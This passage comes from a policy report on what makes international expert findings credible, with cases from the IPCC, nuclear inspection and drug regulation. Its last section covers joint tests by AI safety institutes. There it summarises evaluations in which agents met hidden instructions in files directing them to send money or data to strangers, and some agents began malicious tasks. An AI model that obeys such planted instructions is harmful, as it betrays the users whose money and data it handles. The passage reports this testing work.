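But the five sentences make different claims, so they don't show one probability rising towards 100%. The reports of 2001, 2007 and 2013 dealt with what had caused most of the recent warming. In 2021 the word "unequivocal" applied to the weaker claim that people had caused some warming, and the guidance lets authors drop the calibrated terms when the evidence is overwhelming. The 2021 report separately estimated that people had warmed the planet's surface by 1.07°C between the late 19th century and the 2010s, with a likely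 range of 0.8 to 1.3°C. Measured warming over the same period was 1.06°C, so on the report's best estimate people had caused practically all of it.

### What readers think "very likely" means

The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested whether readers understand calibrated language as intended. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), they gave 223 volunteers 13 sentences from the 2007 reports and asked what probability each one conveyed. Some volunteers saw only the sentences, some could also consult the IPCC's table of terms, and others saw a numerical range printed next to each term.

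The volunteers tended to read "very likely" as well under 90% and "very unlikely" as well over 10%, even when they had the table. Their beliefs about climate change also influenced their answers. Printing the numbers inside the sentence brought their answers closer to what the IPCC meant.

In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), Budescu and other colleagues repeated the test with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. People generally placed "very likely" between 55% and 90%, and "very unlikely" between 15% and 45%. Again, putting numbers in the sentence helped.

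These were members of the public, and officials who have spent a week negotiating the summary presumably know what "likely" means. But most people who use the summary weren't at the session, and the common vocabulary helped the authors agree with each other more than it helped readers understand them. Putting the percentages in the text would add only a few characters per sentence, but in 2021 the IPCC still gave them in a footnote.

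### The Himalayan glaciers

The IPCC's most embarrassing error was the claim, in a chapter of its 2007 volume on impacts, that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at the current rate. Many of these glaciers are hundreds of metres thick and were thinning by roughly a metre a year or less, so they could not have vanished in under 30 years.

The authors took the 2035 date from a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF, which had taken it from a 1999 article in the magazine *New Scientist*. A Russian glaciologist had earlier published an estimate for 2350, and somebody may have swapped the digits. During the review, Japan's government asked how certain the statement was, but the authors kept it. When a paper from the Indian government challenged the IPCC's picture of the glaciers in late 2009, the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed it as "voodoo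 science". In January 2010 the IPCC admitted that the date was poorly substantiated and expressed regret.

A mistake that a glaciologist could spot at once remained in the chapter despite tens of thousands of review comments. Outsiders could trace it because the chapter cited its source. The wrong date did not appear in the summary, which governments had approved line by line, but that probably had more to do with the summary's length than with the delegates' knowledge of glaciers.

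The UN and the IPCC then asked the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures, as Hicks and Ward recount. The council reported in August 2010 that the process had worked well overall. It recommended stronger review editors, a policy on conflicts of interest, an executive committee to act between the yearly meetings, and a quicker way to correct errors. It also found that some statements in the volume on impacts expressed high confidence with little evidence.

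The IPCC set up groups to work on its governance, conflicts of interest and communications. That November, Mastrandrea and colleagues finished guidance on calibrated language that incorporated several of the council's points. A year later, the IPCC (2011) revised its review procedures at a meeting in Kampala. Authors must now check the quality of every source they cite. Newspapers and magazines generally don't count as valid sources of scientific information, and blogs and social media never do. The WWF report might still qualify, so the outcome would depend on whether the authors followed its footnote to the magazine.

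Anyone can now report an error to the IPCC's secretariat. If the working group's leaders think the claim deserves action, they consult the chapter's authors. If the authors deny the error, a small group new to the claim reviews it. If that group and the authors still can't agree, the IPCC's chair appoints at least three experts who had no part in the assessment. The procedure covers only mistakes that the authors could have avoided at the time, so people can't use it to reopen a scientific argument or demand an update.

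### The figures that disappeared in Berlin

In April 2014 delegates met in Berlin to approve the summary of the volume on mitigation. The draft contained figures that grouped countries by income and showed that emissions had recently grown fastest in upper-middle-income countries, a group that included China. Several governments, mostly of developing countries, objected. They were about to negotiate the Paris Agreement, and they feared that others would use the income groups to assign new obligations. The delegates removed the figures and the accompanying text.

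Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained in an open letter that delegates had also deleted almost 75% of his part of the summary. He said they could agree only by cutting whatever made any government uncomfortable. David Victor, another leading author, and two colleagues objected in the journal *Science* to the loss of the income groups. Policymakers need to know where emissions are growing, and most will not look for the answer in the full report's chapters.

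Navroz Dubash and two others who helped write the volume took a different view in the same issue, pointing out that the choice of categories has political consequences even when the data are accurate. A chart of recent growth draws attention to China, while one of total emissions since 1850 draws attention to the United States and Europe. Delegates could therefore object to the income groups without trying to hide a fact. The figures also remained in the chapters and in a longer technical summary, which governments do not edit line by line.

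Other defenders argue that approval binds governments to whatever text remains. A minister who tells a climate conference that the science is unsettled can expect a colleague to read out the sentence that his own delegation approved. This argument has some merit, but governments have found ways to avoid being bound. In October 2018 the United States, along with other governments, approved a summary on 1.5°C of warming but said it did not necessarily endorse the findings. Two months later it joined Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait in stopping a UN conference from formally welcoming the report. Still, none of the four had managed to remove the main findings from the summary.

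Large deletions also seem to be the exception. In *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (2016), Katharine Mach and colleagues compared successive versions of the summaries from the fifth assessment and found that government review and approval generally made the text longer. Much of the new text explained or qualified what was already there. The deletions in Berlin came where the findings touched on which countries should cut emissions, which governments were about to negotiate. In 2021, by contrast, they approved the word "unequivocal" in a statement about the physical science. Others have weighed the gain against such losses differently, and neither the International AI Safety Report nor the UN's scientific panel on AI needs line-by-line approval.

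### A dispute about dates

Governments control the timetable as well as the summary, and since 2024 they have been unable to agree on a timetable for the seventh assessment. The second global stocktake, a formal review under the Paris Agreement of the world's progress on climate change, ends at the COP33 climate summit in late 2028. Many developed countries, small island states and the poorest countries want all three volumes by then. According to *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026), Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted. They argue that a slower schedule would protect scientific rigour, ease the burden of reviewing and let more countries take part.

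By October 2026 delegates had narrowed the choice to four timetables, which Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, set out:

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

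The physical science volume would come out by May 2028 under every option, so the governments are arguing about the two volumes that deal most directly with who needs help and who should cut emissions. Even under the fastest options, those two would come out after the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028, but before the summit where governments draw their conclusions.

The case for more time has some merit. The bureaus chose the authors in August 2025, so the physical science group would have about two years and nine months to finish. Its predecessors took three and a half years to write the 2021 report, although the pandemic slowed them down. But Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the October meeting reported that a climate envoy from a Pacific island state called the delay a "travesty". Governments that want a later date also gain from each failure to decide, because the authors need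 to know their deadlines.

The meeting in Addis Ababa in October was the sixth in a row to end without a timetable. Governments could not agree on a budget either, and the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, suspended the session. When it resumed online in December, governments agreed on a budget for 2027, which La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos* put at $11.7 million. They postponed the decision on the timetable until they meet in Singapore in March 2027, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Skea had warned in April that all three volumes could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments decided on the timetable before the end of 2026. The IPCC announced that its work could continue, which Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, called "misleading" because the work would go on under very difficult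 conditions.

### The American withdrawal

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the US government to leave 66 international bodies, including the IPCC (*Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, Federal Register, 2026). But the IPCC has no procedure for leaving. Any member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization may take part, and a government that no longer wants to can stop sending delegates, authors and money.

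The United States had already done so. In early 2025 it kept its officials from attending a meeting in Hangzhou, the first it had missed since 1988. NASA ended its contract to support the working group on mitigation, and the government nominated no authors for the seventh assessment. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the withdrawal, the United States paid nothing in 2025, after supplying about $67 million, or about 30% of all voluntary contributions in the IPCC's history. Other countries made up the difference when the first Trump administration cut its payments in 2017, but this time other contributions were falling too.

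The IPCC has lost some American expertise, but American scientists still take part. Universities with observer status can nominate experts directly, and the USAA–IPCC, an alliance of such universities, helps them participate. Carbon Brief counted 55 authors at American institutions, about 8% of the 664 experts whom the IPCC selected for the three volumes. The Japan Times (2025) reported that about 18% of past authors had come from the United States.

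In November 2026 the US government was still absent from the UN climate talks. Democratic politicians attended anyway, after their party's gains in the congressional elections, and promised that the country would return to the Paris Agreement (Volcovici, 2026, *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*). But only the president can send a delegation to the IPCC. If the government stays away, it will have no say in the wording of the new summaries, and nobody will be able to hold it to a text it did not approve. Under the two slower timetables, the mitigation summary would come up for approval after the next president takes office in January 2029, and an American delegation could take part again.

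## Which features made these findings credible?

Governments accepted nuclear, drug, aviation and climate findings for partly different reasons, but eight features recur across the four arrangements. No arrangement has all eight. For each feature, the table lists the arrangement that shows it most clearly and one that lacked it, at least in part.

| Feature | Clearest example | Weak or missing |
|---|---|---|
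| A bounded question with an agreed unit | IAEA: is a significant quantity, such as 8 kg of plutonium, missing? | IPCC in 1995: a "discernible" human influence, with no number |
| Access to the thing examined, backed by a duty | Drug regulators: a company that withholds its data gets no approval | IPCC: authors can't demand unpublished data |
| Checked competence of those who measure | OECD laboratory rules: each country inspects its laboratories while foreign teams watch | Aviation in 2017: 45 FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees |
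| Separation of the finding from the decision | Drug regulators: the FDA and EMA accepted the same lecanemab trial and decided differently | Aviation: a certificate is also a permission |
| Graded wording that allows "no conclusion" | IAEA: no conclusion for 2025 on some of Iran's declared material | Drug regulators: they must eventually approve or refuse |
| A reserved right to recheck or dissent | Aviation: the importing authority can examine the design itself | IAEA: governments generally can't repeat its inspections |
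| Repair after failure | IAEA: new powers to look for undeclared material after Iraq | IPCC: delegates can still delete findings, as they did in Berlin |
| A gain for those who accept the result | Aviation: countries with few engineers can still buy airliners | IPCC: oil exporters gain little from its main findings |

The IPCC accounts for four of the eight gaps, yet governments worldwide rely on its reports. A gap does less harm when something else makes up for it. IPCC authors can't demand anyone's data, but they work mostly from published papers that any government's scientists can check. Governments can't repeat an IAEA inspection, but laboratories in rival countries analyse the same dust samples. Nothing similar made up for the FAA's thin supervision of Boeing, because EASA had relied on the same findings.

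A legal duty to give access works best when the examiner can refuse something that the examined party wants. Iran has a treaty obligation to admit inspectors, but the IAEA can't force it to open a tunnel. A drug regulator that doesn't get the data it needs only has to withhold approval, and the company loses money until it complies.

Separating findings from decisions lets governments accept an unwelcome fact without committing themselves to a policy. Aviation authorities could not do this in March 2019, because the FAA's statement that the 737 MAX was airworthy also meant that airlines could keep flying it. Any country that grounded the aircraft therefore had to contradict the FAA openly.

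### Relevance, credibility and fairness

*Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) offers one theory of why only some expert advice influences decisions. It covers water management, farm research, fisheries and the forecasting of El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that changes the weather in many countries.

When one scientist advises one official, the advice needs salience, which means it must bear on a choice the official faces. If a second scientist disagrees, the official must decide whom to believe, so the advice also needs credibility. If a second official with different interests joins them, the advice needs legitimacy too: both officials have to feel that the scientists worked fairly and considered their concerns.

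Advice that falls too far short on any one of these will probably fail, even if it does very well on the other two. According to *Volcano alert level systems*, most of the same researchers published a better-known version of the theory in 2003, which drew on more than 30 case studies.

Efforts to improve one quality can damage another. Scientists who ask officials what they need to know will produce more useful answers, but outsiders may suspect political interference. If scientists keep officials away, they may answer questions that nobody asked. The IPCC's approval sessions give governments more reason to regard a summary as fair, but they also lead to deletions like those in Berlin. Fairness was a problem from the start. Cash and colleagues note that participants from developing countries complained that the IPCC had too few scientists from their part of the world.

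Most ministers can't evaluate a plutonium measurement, so they judge it by who made it, how they made it and whether the same organisation has been right before. Checks on laboratories and a record of correcting mistakes can therefore persuade people who will never read the technical report.

### Trust that needs upkeep

The law and politics scholars Nicolaidis and Shaffer (2005), in *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes*, are more concerned with what happens after governments agree to rely on each other. They argue that mutual recognition is always conditional and that governments have to keep managing it. Governments can adjust four things:

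- what a foreign system must show before recognition begins
- how automatically they accept its results
- which products or activities they include
- how they check on each other afterwards

A government that is unsure about a foreign system can start with a few low-risk products and add others once it has seen the results. It can also accept weaker evidence at the start in return for closer checks later.

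Aviation fits this account well. After the MAX crashes, EASA looked harder at American flight controls but kept the streamlined route for simpler projects.

Nicolaidis and Shaffer distinguish trust between particular officials from confidence in a whole system, which depends on knowing how that system works. A regulator may trust a foreign colleague she has known for years, but he could retire, or his agency could change its rules. Regular visits, audits and notices of new rules give her a more durable basis for confidence, but they require money and staff time that busy agencies may not be willing to spend.

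Recognition agreements generally let either side withdraw. That right protects the importing country only if it can keep the product out. Nicolaidis and Shaffer give the example of foreign satellite television, which the British government could hardly stop people from watching.

### One treaty with six annexes

The 1998 agreement between the United States and the EU is a better test of these ideas because parts of it failed. The two sides finished negotiating in June 1997 and signed it the following May. The *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* (1998) has a general framework and six annexes, each for a different kind of product. The annexes on equipment relied mostly on laboratories in the exporting country, and the one on drugs relied on each side's reports of factory inspections.

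| Annex | American agency | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications equipment | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Worked |
| Electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with each other) | FCC | Worked |
| Electrical safety | Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) | Did not work |
| Medical devices | FDA | Did not work |
| Drug factory inspections | FDA | Began working in 2017, covered every EU country by 2019 |
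| Recreational craft | Coast Guard | Inactive since 2006 |

Telecommunications had strong support from industry. Correia de Brito and colleagues explain that phones and network equipment have to work together, and that their makers depend on international supply chains in which testing delays are expensive. The FCC was also willing to change how it worked. Until 1998 only the FCC could certify new telecommunications equipment, but it then began to let private laboratories do so. Nicolaidis and Shaffer report that European officials doubted that the United States could vouch for its many private laboratories, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology set up a programme to oversee them.

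The electrical safety annex offered American companies almost nothing. American exporters didn't need a recognised laboratory, because the EU let manufacturers declare that their own electrical products met the rules. European exporters did need one, because OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, required independent testing. The annex would therefore have helped European companies compete in America and brought new competition for the laboratories OSHA had already approved. A trade association of about 450 American electrical manufacturers initially opposed the annex, and no American group pressed OSHA to carry it out. By 2002 the EU was preparing to withdraw.

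OSHA also had safety reasons for caution. Its approved laboratories must be independent of the manufacturers whose products they test, and OSHA staff audit each laboratory on site every year. The laboratories usually inspect each factory two to four times a year. The European Commission later asked OSHA to accept manufacturers' own declarations, but OSHA refused and explained why in *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Supplier's Declaration of Conformity* (2010). American law required a "high degree" of protection for workers, and supporters of self-declaration had not supplied valid statistics showing that it met this standard. In an earlier review, OSHA had concluded that it lacked many of the powers self-declaration would require, such as the power to recall unsafe products.

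Although the refusal came long after the annex had failed and concerned manufacturers rather than foreign laboratories, it is still good evidence of how OSHA thought. OSHA added that it was not calling the European system deficient for European purposes. The two sides had given their regulators different powers, so a form of proof adequate in Europe could be inadequate in America.

For medical devices, the FDA would have had to accept reports from private European firms that manufacturers paid to assess their products. Consumer groups from both sides of the Atlantic objected. TACD's *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001) called it unacceptable to hand a regulator's duties to private bodies in another country. The negotiators had limited the risk by restricting the agreement to simple products such as bandages and some listed devices of moderate risk. The FDA could add more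 after a trial period, but never the most dangerous devices. These limits also reduced what companies stood to gain.

More than two years after the signing, the FDA's plan for building confidence in the European assessors was still a draft. The seventh version, *Implementation Plan for the Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2000), was released in October 2000 and marked "Not for Implementation". According to Pelkmans and Correia de Brito (2015), wider and less formal cooperation on both devices and medicines eventually overtook the treaty. For example, a single audit of a device factory can now serve regulators in the United States, Canada, Japan, Brazil and Australia.

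The FDA had more to gain from the drug annex. It was responsible for 3.7 million import shipments in 1996, up from 500,000 in 1970, and an inspector who did not have to visit a factory in Germany could visit one in a country with weaker supervision. But the FDA first had to decide whether the inspectorates of the 15 countries then in the EU were equivalent to its own. The annex allowed three years for this, and the FDA did not finish in time.

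The annex was revived after the US Congress gave the FDA explicit power in 2012 to rely on foreign inspectorates that could meet American requirements. From 2014, FDA staff observed EU countries auditing each other's inspectorates. The FDA began to rely on eight of these inspectorates in November 2017 and recognised the last of the 28 in July 2019, 21 years after the treaty was signed.

### What the annexes had in common

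Some of the eight features were common to all six annexes, so they can't explain why the annexes turned out so differently. Under the *Agreement on Mutual Recognition*, neither side had to accept the other's product rules, so each kept control of its own decisions, and each could suspend recognition. American officials wrote both protections into *Title 21* (1998), the US regulations that put the drug and device annexes into effect. Regulators might have refused to sign without these protections, but the protections did not make the agreement work.

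The annexes differed more in what each side would gain and in whether regulators had satisfied themselves that the foreign assessors were competent. For drugs, at least, the prospect of gain was not enough, because the FDA wanted to observe the audits of the European inspectorates before relying on them.

The FCC could also be more trusting than the FDA because a faulty telephone is less likely to kill someone than a contaminated drug. Six annexes are too few to separate the effect of this difference in risk from the effects of industry support and each agency's habits.

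Common product rules might have helped too. If two countries have different rules, a laboratory must learn both, and a manufacturer may still need to test its product twice or even make two versions. After several years' experience, the European Commission concluded in 2004 that agreements of this kind were unattainable in practice, and it preferred to start from common or equivalent rules. Correia de Brito and colleagues note that a separate agreement between the United States and the EU on marine equipment builds on shared international rules. However, the telecommunications annex worked without common rules, so they aren't always essential.

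### The trouble with studying survivors

The IAEA, the ICH, the aviation agreements and the IPCC are all still operating, and people study them partly because they succeeded. The features they share may be just as common among arrangements that collapsed or that nobody used. Suppose 90% of international technical bodies rely on expert review, whether or not governments believe them. Four bodies picked at random would all use it about 66% of the time (0.9⁴), so we would learn very little from finding it in four successful ones. If only half of all bodies used expert review, the chance would be about 6%, and finding it in all four would be more informative.

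Four cases are also too few to show which combinations of features work, because eight features can be present or absent in 256 ways. Someone else could probably draw up a different list that fits the same four histories equally well.

Failed assessments can help a little in identifying which features matter. In 1995 the UN Environment Programme published the Global Biodiversity Assessment, a large scientific survey of the world's species and ecosystems. Like the IPCC's reports, it drew on many respected scientists. But according to Cash and colleagues, its main intended readers, the governments in the biodiversity treaty, had little interest in the questions it addressed and largely ignored it. When governments created a permanent biodiversity panel in 2012, they gave themselves control over the scope of its reports and line-by-line approval of the summaries, as in the IPCC. They evidently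 thought the earlier assessment had lacked such control, though one failure and one imitation are limited evidence.

Failures are also harder to find. Correia de Brito and colleagues report that governments rarely publish information on how their recognition agreements work in practice. An agreement can stay in force for years without any laboratory using it, and researchers who count signed agreements will then overestimate how often recognition succeeds.

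Another danger is explaining every outcome after the fact. If governments ignored a report, a researcher can always say that it lacked salience. Nicolaidis and Shaffer warn of the same problem with their idea of compatible regulatory systems. Compatibility can explain why recognition succeeds only if somebody measures it separately from the result. Researchers need to assess the eight features separately from the outcome too. For instance, before the electrical safety annex took effect, an observer could have seen that American exporters would gain almost nothing from it.

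Some of these features may also have resulted from success rather than caused it. Governments gave the IAEA new powers after its failure in Iraq partly because they still needed someone to inspect nuclear plants, but they had much less reason to rescue the annex on recreational craft.

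## Do AI safety institutes get the same result when they test the same model?

Before the FDA relied on European factory inspectors, its staff spent years watching them work. AI institutes can check each other more quickly by testing the same model and comparing scores. The Network has published three joint exercises since 2024. In the first, three institutes gave the same tests to the same model, and on one test their scores differed by more than nine points.

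### Three institutes, one model

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) called the exercise a proof of concept. The Network chose public tests that were probably too easy to show differences between the best models, because it wanted to learn how institutes could test together rather than how good Llama was.

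One test was GSM8K, a set of maths problems for schoolchildren. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the Americans and Singaporeans used the same eight. Even so, Singapore's first score was 89.9%, compared with 96.4% for the Americans.

The teams exchanged code and records of the model's answers, and found two causes. The institutes' programs differed in how they picked the final answer out of several lines of reasoning. The institutes also allowed the model different amounts of text, and a model that reaches the limit before giving an answer gets no credit. After the teams dealt with both problems, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

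| Institute | GSM8K (maths), % | SQuAD 2.0 (reading), % | Instructions for SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (at first 89.9) | 77.5 | Basic, with four worked examples |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | Basic, no examples |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning, no examples |

A minister who saw only Singapore's first figure would have thought the model got one problem in ten wrong, when the corrected figure was about one in 26.

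In SQuAD 2.0, the model reads a passage and answers questions about it, some of which the passage doesn't answer. The model loses marks if it makes up an answer. The score is 2PR / (P + R), where P (precision) is the share of the model's answer that is right and R (recall) is the share of the right answer that the model gave.

This time the teams varied their prompts to see how much this affected the score. The American team spent extra time refining detailed instructions, and the model scored 9.4 points higher than it did with the British team's basic ones. Neither team made a mistake. The British score is probably closer to what a casual user would get, and the American score to what the model can do with good instructions.

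### How measurement laboratories show that they agree

Measurement laboratories have faced this problem for much longer. In 1889 the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), an intergovernmental body near Paris, compared many countries' copies of the metre and the kilogram with the originals. Since 1999 national measurement institutes have had an arrangement for recognising each other's calibration certificates. Henson and Guliyeva, in *Review of the implementation and operation of the CIPM MRA*, counted 102 signatory institutes and more than 1,700 comparisons in its public database. NSAI's *The essential points of the BIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement (MRA)* explains that the arrangement is also meant to give governments a technical basis for wider agreements on trade and regulation.

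The most demanding of these exercises is the key comparison. Salzenstein, Wu and Pavlyuchenko (2025), in *The Critical Role of International Comparisons in Global Metrology System*, describe how it works:

1. One laboratory, the pilot, writes a protocol that covers what to measure, how to do it and how to report the result. An expert committee has to approve it.
2. The pilot chooses an object to send round, such as a weight or a microphone, and checks that it will survive the journey unchanged.
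3. Each laboratory measures the object and reports a value, with a full account of its uncertainty. The pilot measures the object again from time to time in case it has drifted.
4. The pilot combines the valid results into a reference value and calculates how far each laboratory is from it.
5. The participants review the draft, the committee approves the final version, and the BIPM publishes it.

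The rules make it hard for a laboratory to adjust its answer to match the others. Under BIPM guidance, a pilot that notices an odd result before the first draft asks the laboratory to check its work but doesn't reveal any figures. Under further BIPM guidance, laboratories can't change or withdraw results once all of them are in and the last deadline has passed. Singapore, by contrast, revised its GSM8K score after seeing the other institutes' code and results. That was sensible in an exercise meant to find such problems, but it means the close final scores, 96.2% and 96.4%, are weak evidence that the two institutes would agree next time.

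Commercial laboratories take part in a simpler version called a proficiency test. An organiser gives many laboratories the same thing to measure and compares each result with a value it has assigned. Accreditation bodies expect laboratories to take part regularly. An organiser could set a similar test for AI institutes by sending them an AI model's answers that human experts had already graded, then counting how often each institute's graders agreed with the experts.

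To decide whether two results agree, laboratories compare the gap between them with the uncertainty that each has stated:

E = |x₁ − x₂| / √(U₁² + U₂²)

x₁ and x₂ are the two results, and U₁ and U₂ are their expanded uncertainties, the margins that should contain the true value about 95% of the time. Eurachem's *Understanding PT performance assessment*, a leaflet from a European network of chemistry laboratories, treats a value below 1 as acceptable. One of the two results is usually the reference value, but the BIPM allows laboratories to be compared in pairs where a reference value makes no technical sense. Comparing pairs suits AI testing better because nobody knows a model's true score.

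Suppose two laboratories measure lead in the same drinking water and report 9.9 ± 0.4 and 10.2 ± 0.3 micrograms per litre. The gap is 0.3 and the combined uncertainty is √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5, so E, the gap divided by the combined uncertainty, is 0.6 and the results agree. If the second laboratory had reported 10.6 ± 0.3, E would be 1.4. When both laboratories have judged their uncertainty correctly and their errors are independent, E exceeds 1 only about 5% of the time, so a value of 1.4 suggests that at least one of them has missed a source of error.

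A laboratory could make sure of passing by stating a huge uncertainty, but it would then be advertising its own imprecision to customers.

### Did the American and British results agree?

For the two institutes' scores in the 2024 pilot, the ratio is:

- GSM8K: 1.6 / √(0.5² + 0.6²) = about 2.0
- SQuAD 2.0: 9.4 / √(0.3² + 0.4²) = about 19

By the laboratories' rule, the institutes disagreed on both tests. But the Network did not say what its margins represented. If they are standard errors, which are about half as wide as expanded uncertainties, both ratios should be halved, to about 1.0 and 9.

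The halved values are probably right. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the usual formula gives standard errors of 0.51 points for the American score and 0.61 for the British one, almost exactly the published margins. With the halved values, the maths scores are a borderline case, but the reading scores still disagree badly.

Even the halved maths ratio may understate the disagreement between the two results. A standard error allows for the chance of drawing easier or harder questions, but both institutes used the same questions. The model got about 47 wrong in the American test and 69 in the British one. The 22 or so extra errors must have come from how the institutes ran the model, how they marked its answers, or randomness in the answers.

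Singapore published no margins, so nobody can calculate its ratio with either partner. Salzenstein and colleagues write that a measurement has no meaning without its uncertainty. Experienced laboratories also leave it out, as three of the participants did in a 2006 comparison of electronic noise measurements.

The larger problem is that the AI institutes' published margins seem to cover only statistical error, and so to leave out the effect of the choice of prompt, which moved the SQuAD score by several points. A measurement laboratory adds up every source of error it can think of, including the calibration and drift of its instruments and the temperature of the room. For their results to agree, the American and British institutes would each have had to state a margin of about 6.6 points, roughly 20 times what they published.

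Laboratories have made the same mistake and corrected it. In 2013 European institutes compared instruments that measure electric charge on tiny airborne particles, and some results were further from the reference value than their stated uncertainty allowed. The participants then looked for sources of error they had missed, such as background noise and faulty flow rates (Salzenstein et al.). In comparisons in 2017 and 2024, many institutes measured more accurately and stated more realistic uncertainties.

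AI institutes could run each test with a dozen reasonable prompts and report the spread of scores. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes tried something like this to make sense of the SQuAD results. Institutes could instead agree on one exact prompt, which would bring their scores much closer together but show only how the model does with that prompt. With either approach, two institutes could agree perfectly on a test that doesn't capture what a model can really do.

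AI institutes have an advantage in one respect, because a downloadable model can be copied exactly, while a physical weight can pick up dust or a scratch in transit. The copies may still behave differently when run, because companies that host models sometimes change their settings or compress them to save money.

### Ten languages and an AI judge

The second exercise, published in February 2025, examined whether models behave as safely in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. Singapore's institute tested two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages ranging from English and French to Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions.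 The institutes produced more than 6,000 translated prompts in total.

Speakers of each language decided whether the answers were acceptable. On average they accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Results were slightly worse in most languages than in English, but never by more than about 10 to 15 points.

An AI model, which the Network calls a judge, graded the same answers. Most large tests depend on judges because people can't read hundreds of thousands of answers. This one disagreed with the human graders on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. Vij and colleagues found the most disagreement in Japanese, at almost 19%, followed by Telugu at 15%, Mandarin at about 11%, and Korean, French and Farsi at between 6 and 9%.

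When the judge and the human grader disagreed, the model had most often given a warning and then harmful help. One prompt asked whether a lock of a named man's hair could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would need and advised consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and included a warning, while the human grader rejected it because it helped someone test another person's DNA.

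Human grades were an imperfect standard too. Most languages had only a few graders, and some changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. The correct grade could also depend on national law. The Canadian institute, which handled Cantonese, pointed out that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's poem "The Waste Land" did not test for a copyright violation in Canada, where the copyright had expired in 2016. The poem is still protected in Britain, so two institutes could grade the same answer differently and both be right.

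The institutes mostly divided this work instead of repeating it. Singapore ran the main tests in all ten languages, and the others translated prompts and graded answers. Australia and Japan did rerun the Mandarin and Japanese tests to check whether running the models elsewhere changed the results. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' summary of the exercise, mentions these reruns but gives no scores for them.

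The exercise also had a smaller part on cyber-security, which the British institute ran. Because of what they learned in the pilot, the institutes agreed on all the prompts before they started. According to the summary, this sped up the review afterwards.

### Testing agents

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which can use tools such as email or a web browser. Singapore led one part, on fraud and leaks of private information, and Britain led the other, on cyber-security (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*).

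In Singapore's part, two agents each attempted 156 tasks in nine languages with simulated tools. Some tasks were plainly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent requests, but a file or website the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send money or data to a stranger. An agent passed if it refused a malicious task or completed an innocent one without causing harm.

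One agent passed about 46% of the time on average and the other about 23%. With 156 tasks, a 46% score has a margin of error of about 8 points, so chance could explain many of the differences between languages. The institutes also ran each combination of agent and language only once.

The two AI judges that graded the agents' work did worse than the judge in the previous exercise. According to UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, one disagreed with human graders about 23% of the time on average, with a range of 15% to 36% across languages. The other disagreed about 28% of the time on average, with a range of 23% to 41%.

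Those averages are less impressive than they look. The humans passed only about 35% of the agents' attempts, so a judge that marked every attempt as a failure without reading it would have disagreed with the humans about 35% of the time.

The automated judges were usually too lenient. In one case, a judge classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. In others, judges passed agents that had started on a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question. In Mandarin, however, both judges were stricter than the humans, so an institute can't correct for the errors by adjusting every score by the same amount.

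The higher disagreement may be partly due to a better procedure. After feedback on the second exercise, Singapore kept the judges' verdicts off the main grading sheet so that they wouldn't influence the human graders. The tasks, models and languages had also changed, so it is impossible to say how much hiding the verdicts mattered.

The cyber-security part came closer to a comparison between institutes. Teams from Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two downloadable models on 119 hacking exercises, first with the same settings to make sure that their systems were consistent. Each team then changed different settings to see which of them affected the score:

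- Doubling the amount of text an agent could use, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of words), solved almost no extra tasks.
- Taking away one of the agent's tools or adding an instruction to reason carefully made no significant difference.
- More attempts at each task made the results steadier, but only up to about five.
- Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, hurt one model and left the other largely unaffected.

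These results are encouraging because they suggest that institutes can differ in some details and still get similar scores. But they come from only two models, and UK AISI warns that stronger models might make good use of the extra text.

The published accounts also disagree about which model's performance dropped at a higher temperature. Seah and colleagues report that it was Model E, while the British summary says it was Model F. One of them presumably swapped the labels. Because the institutes did not name the models, an outsider can't rerun the test to find out which is right.

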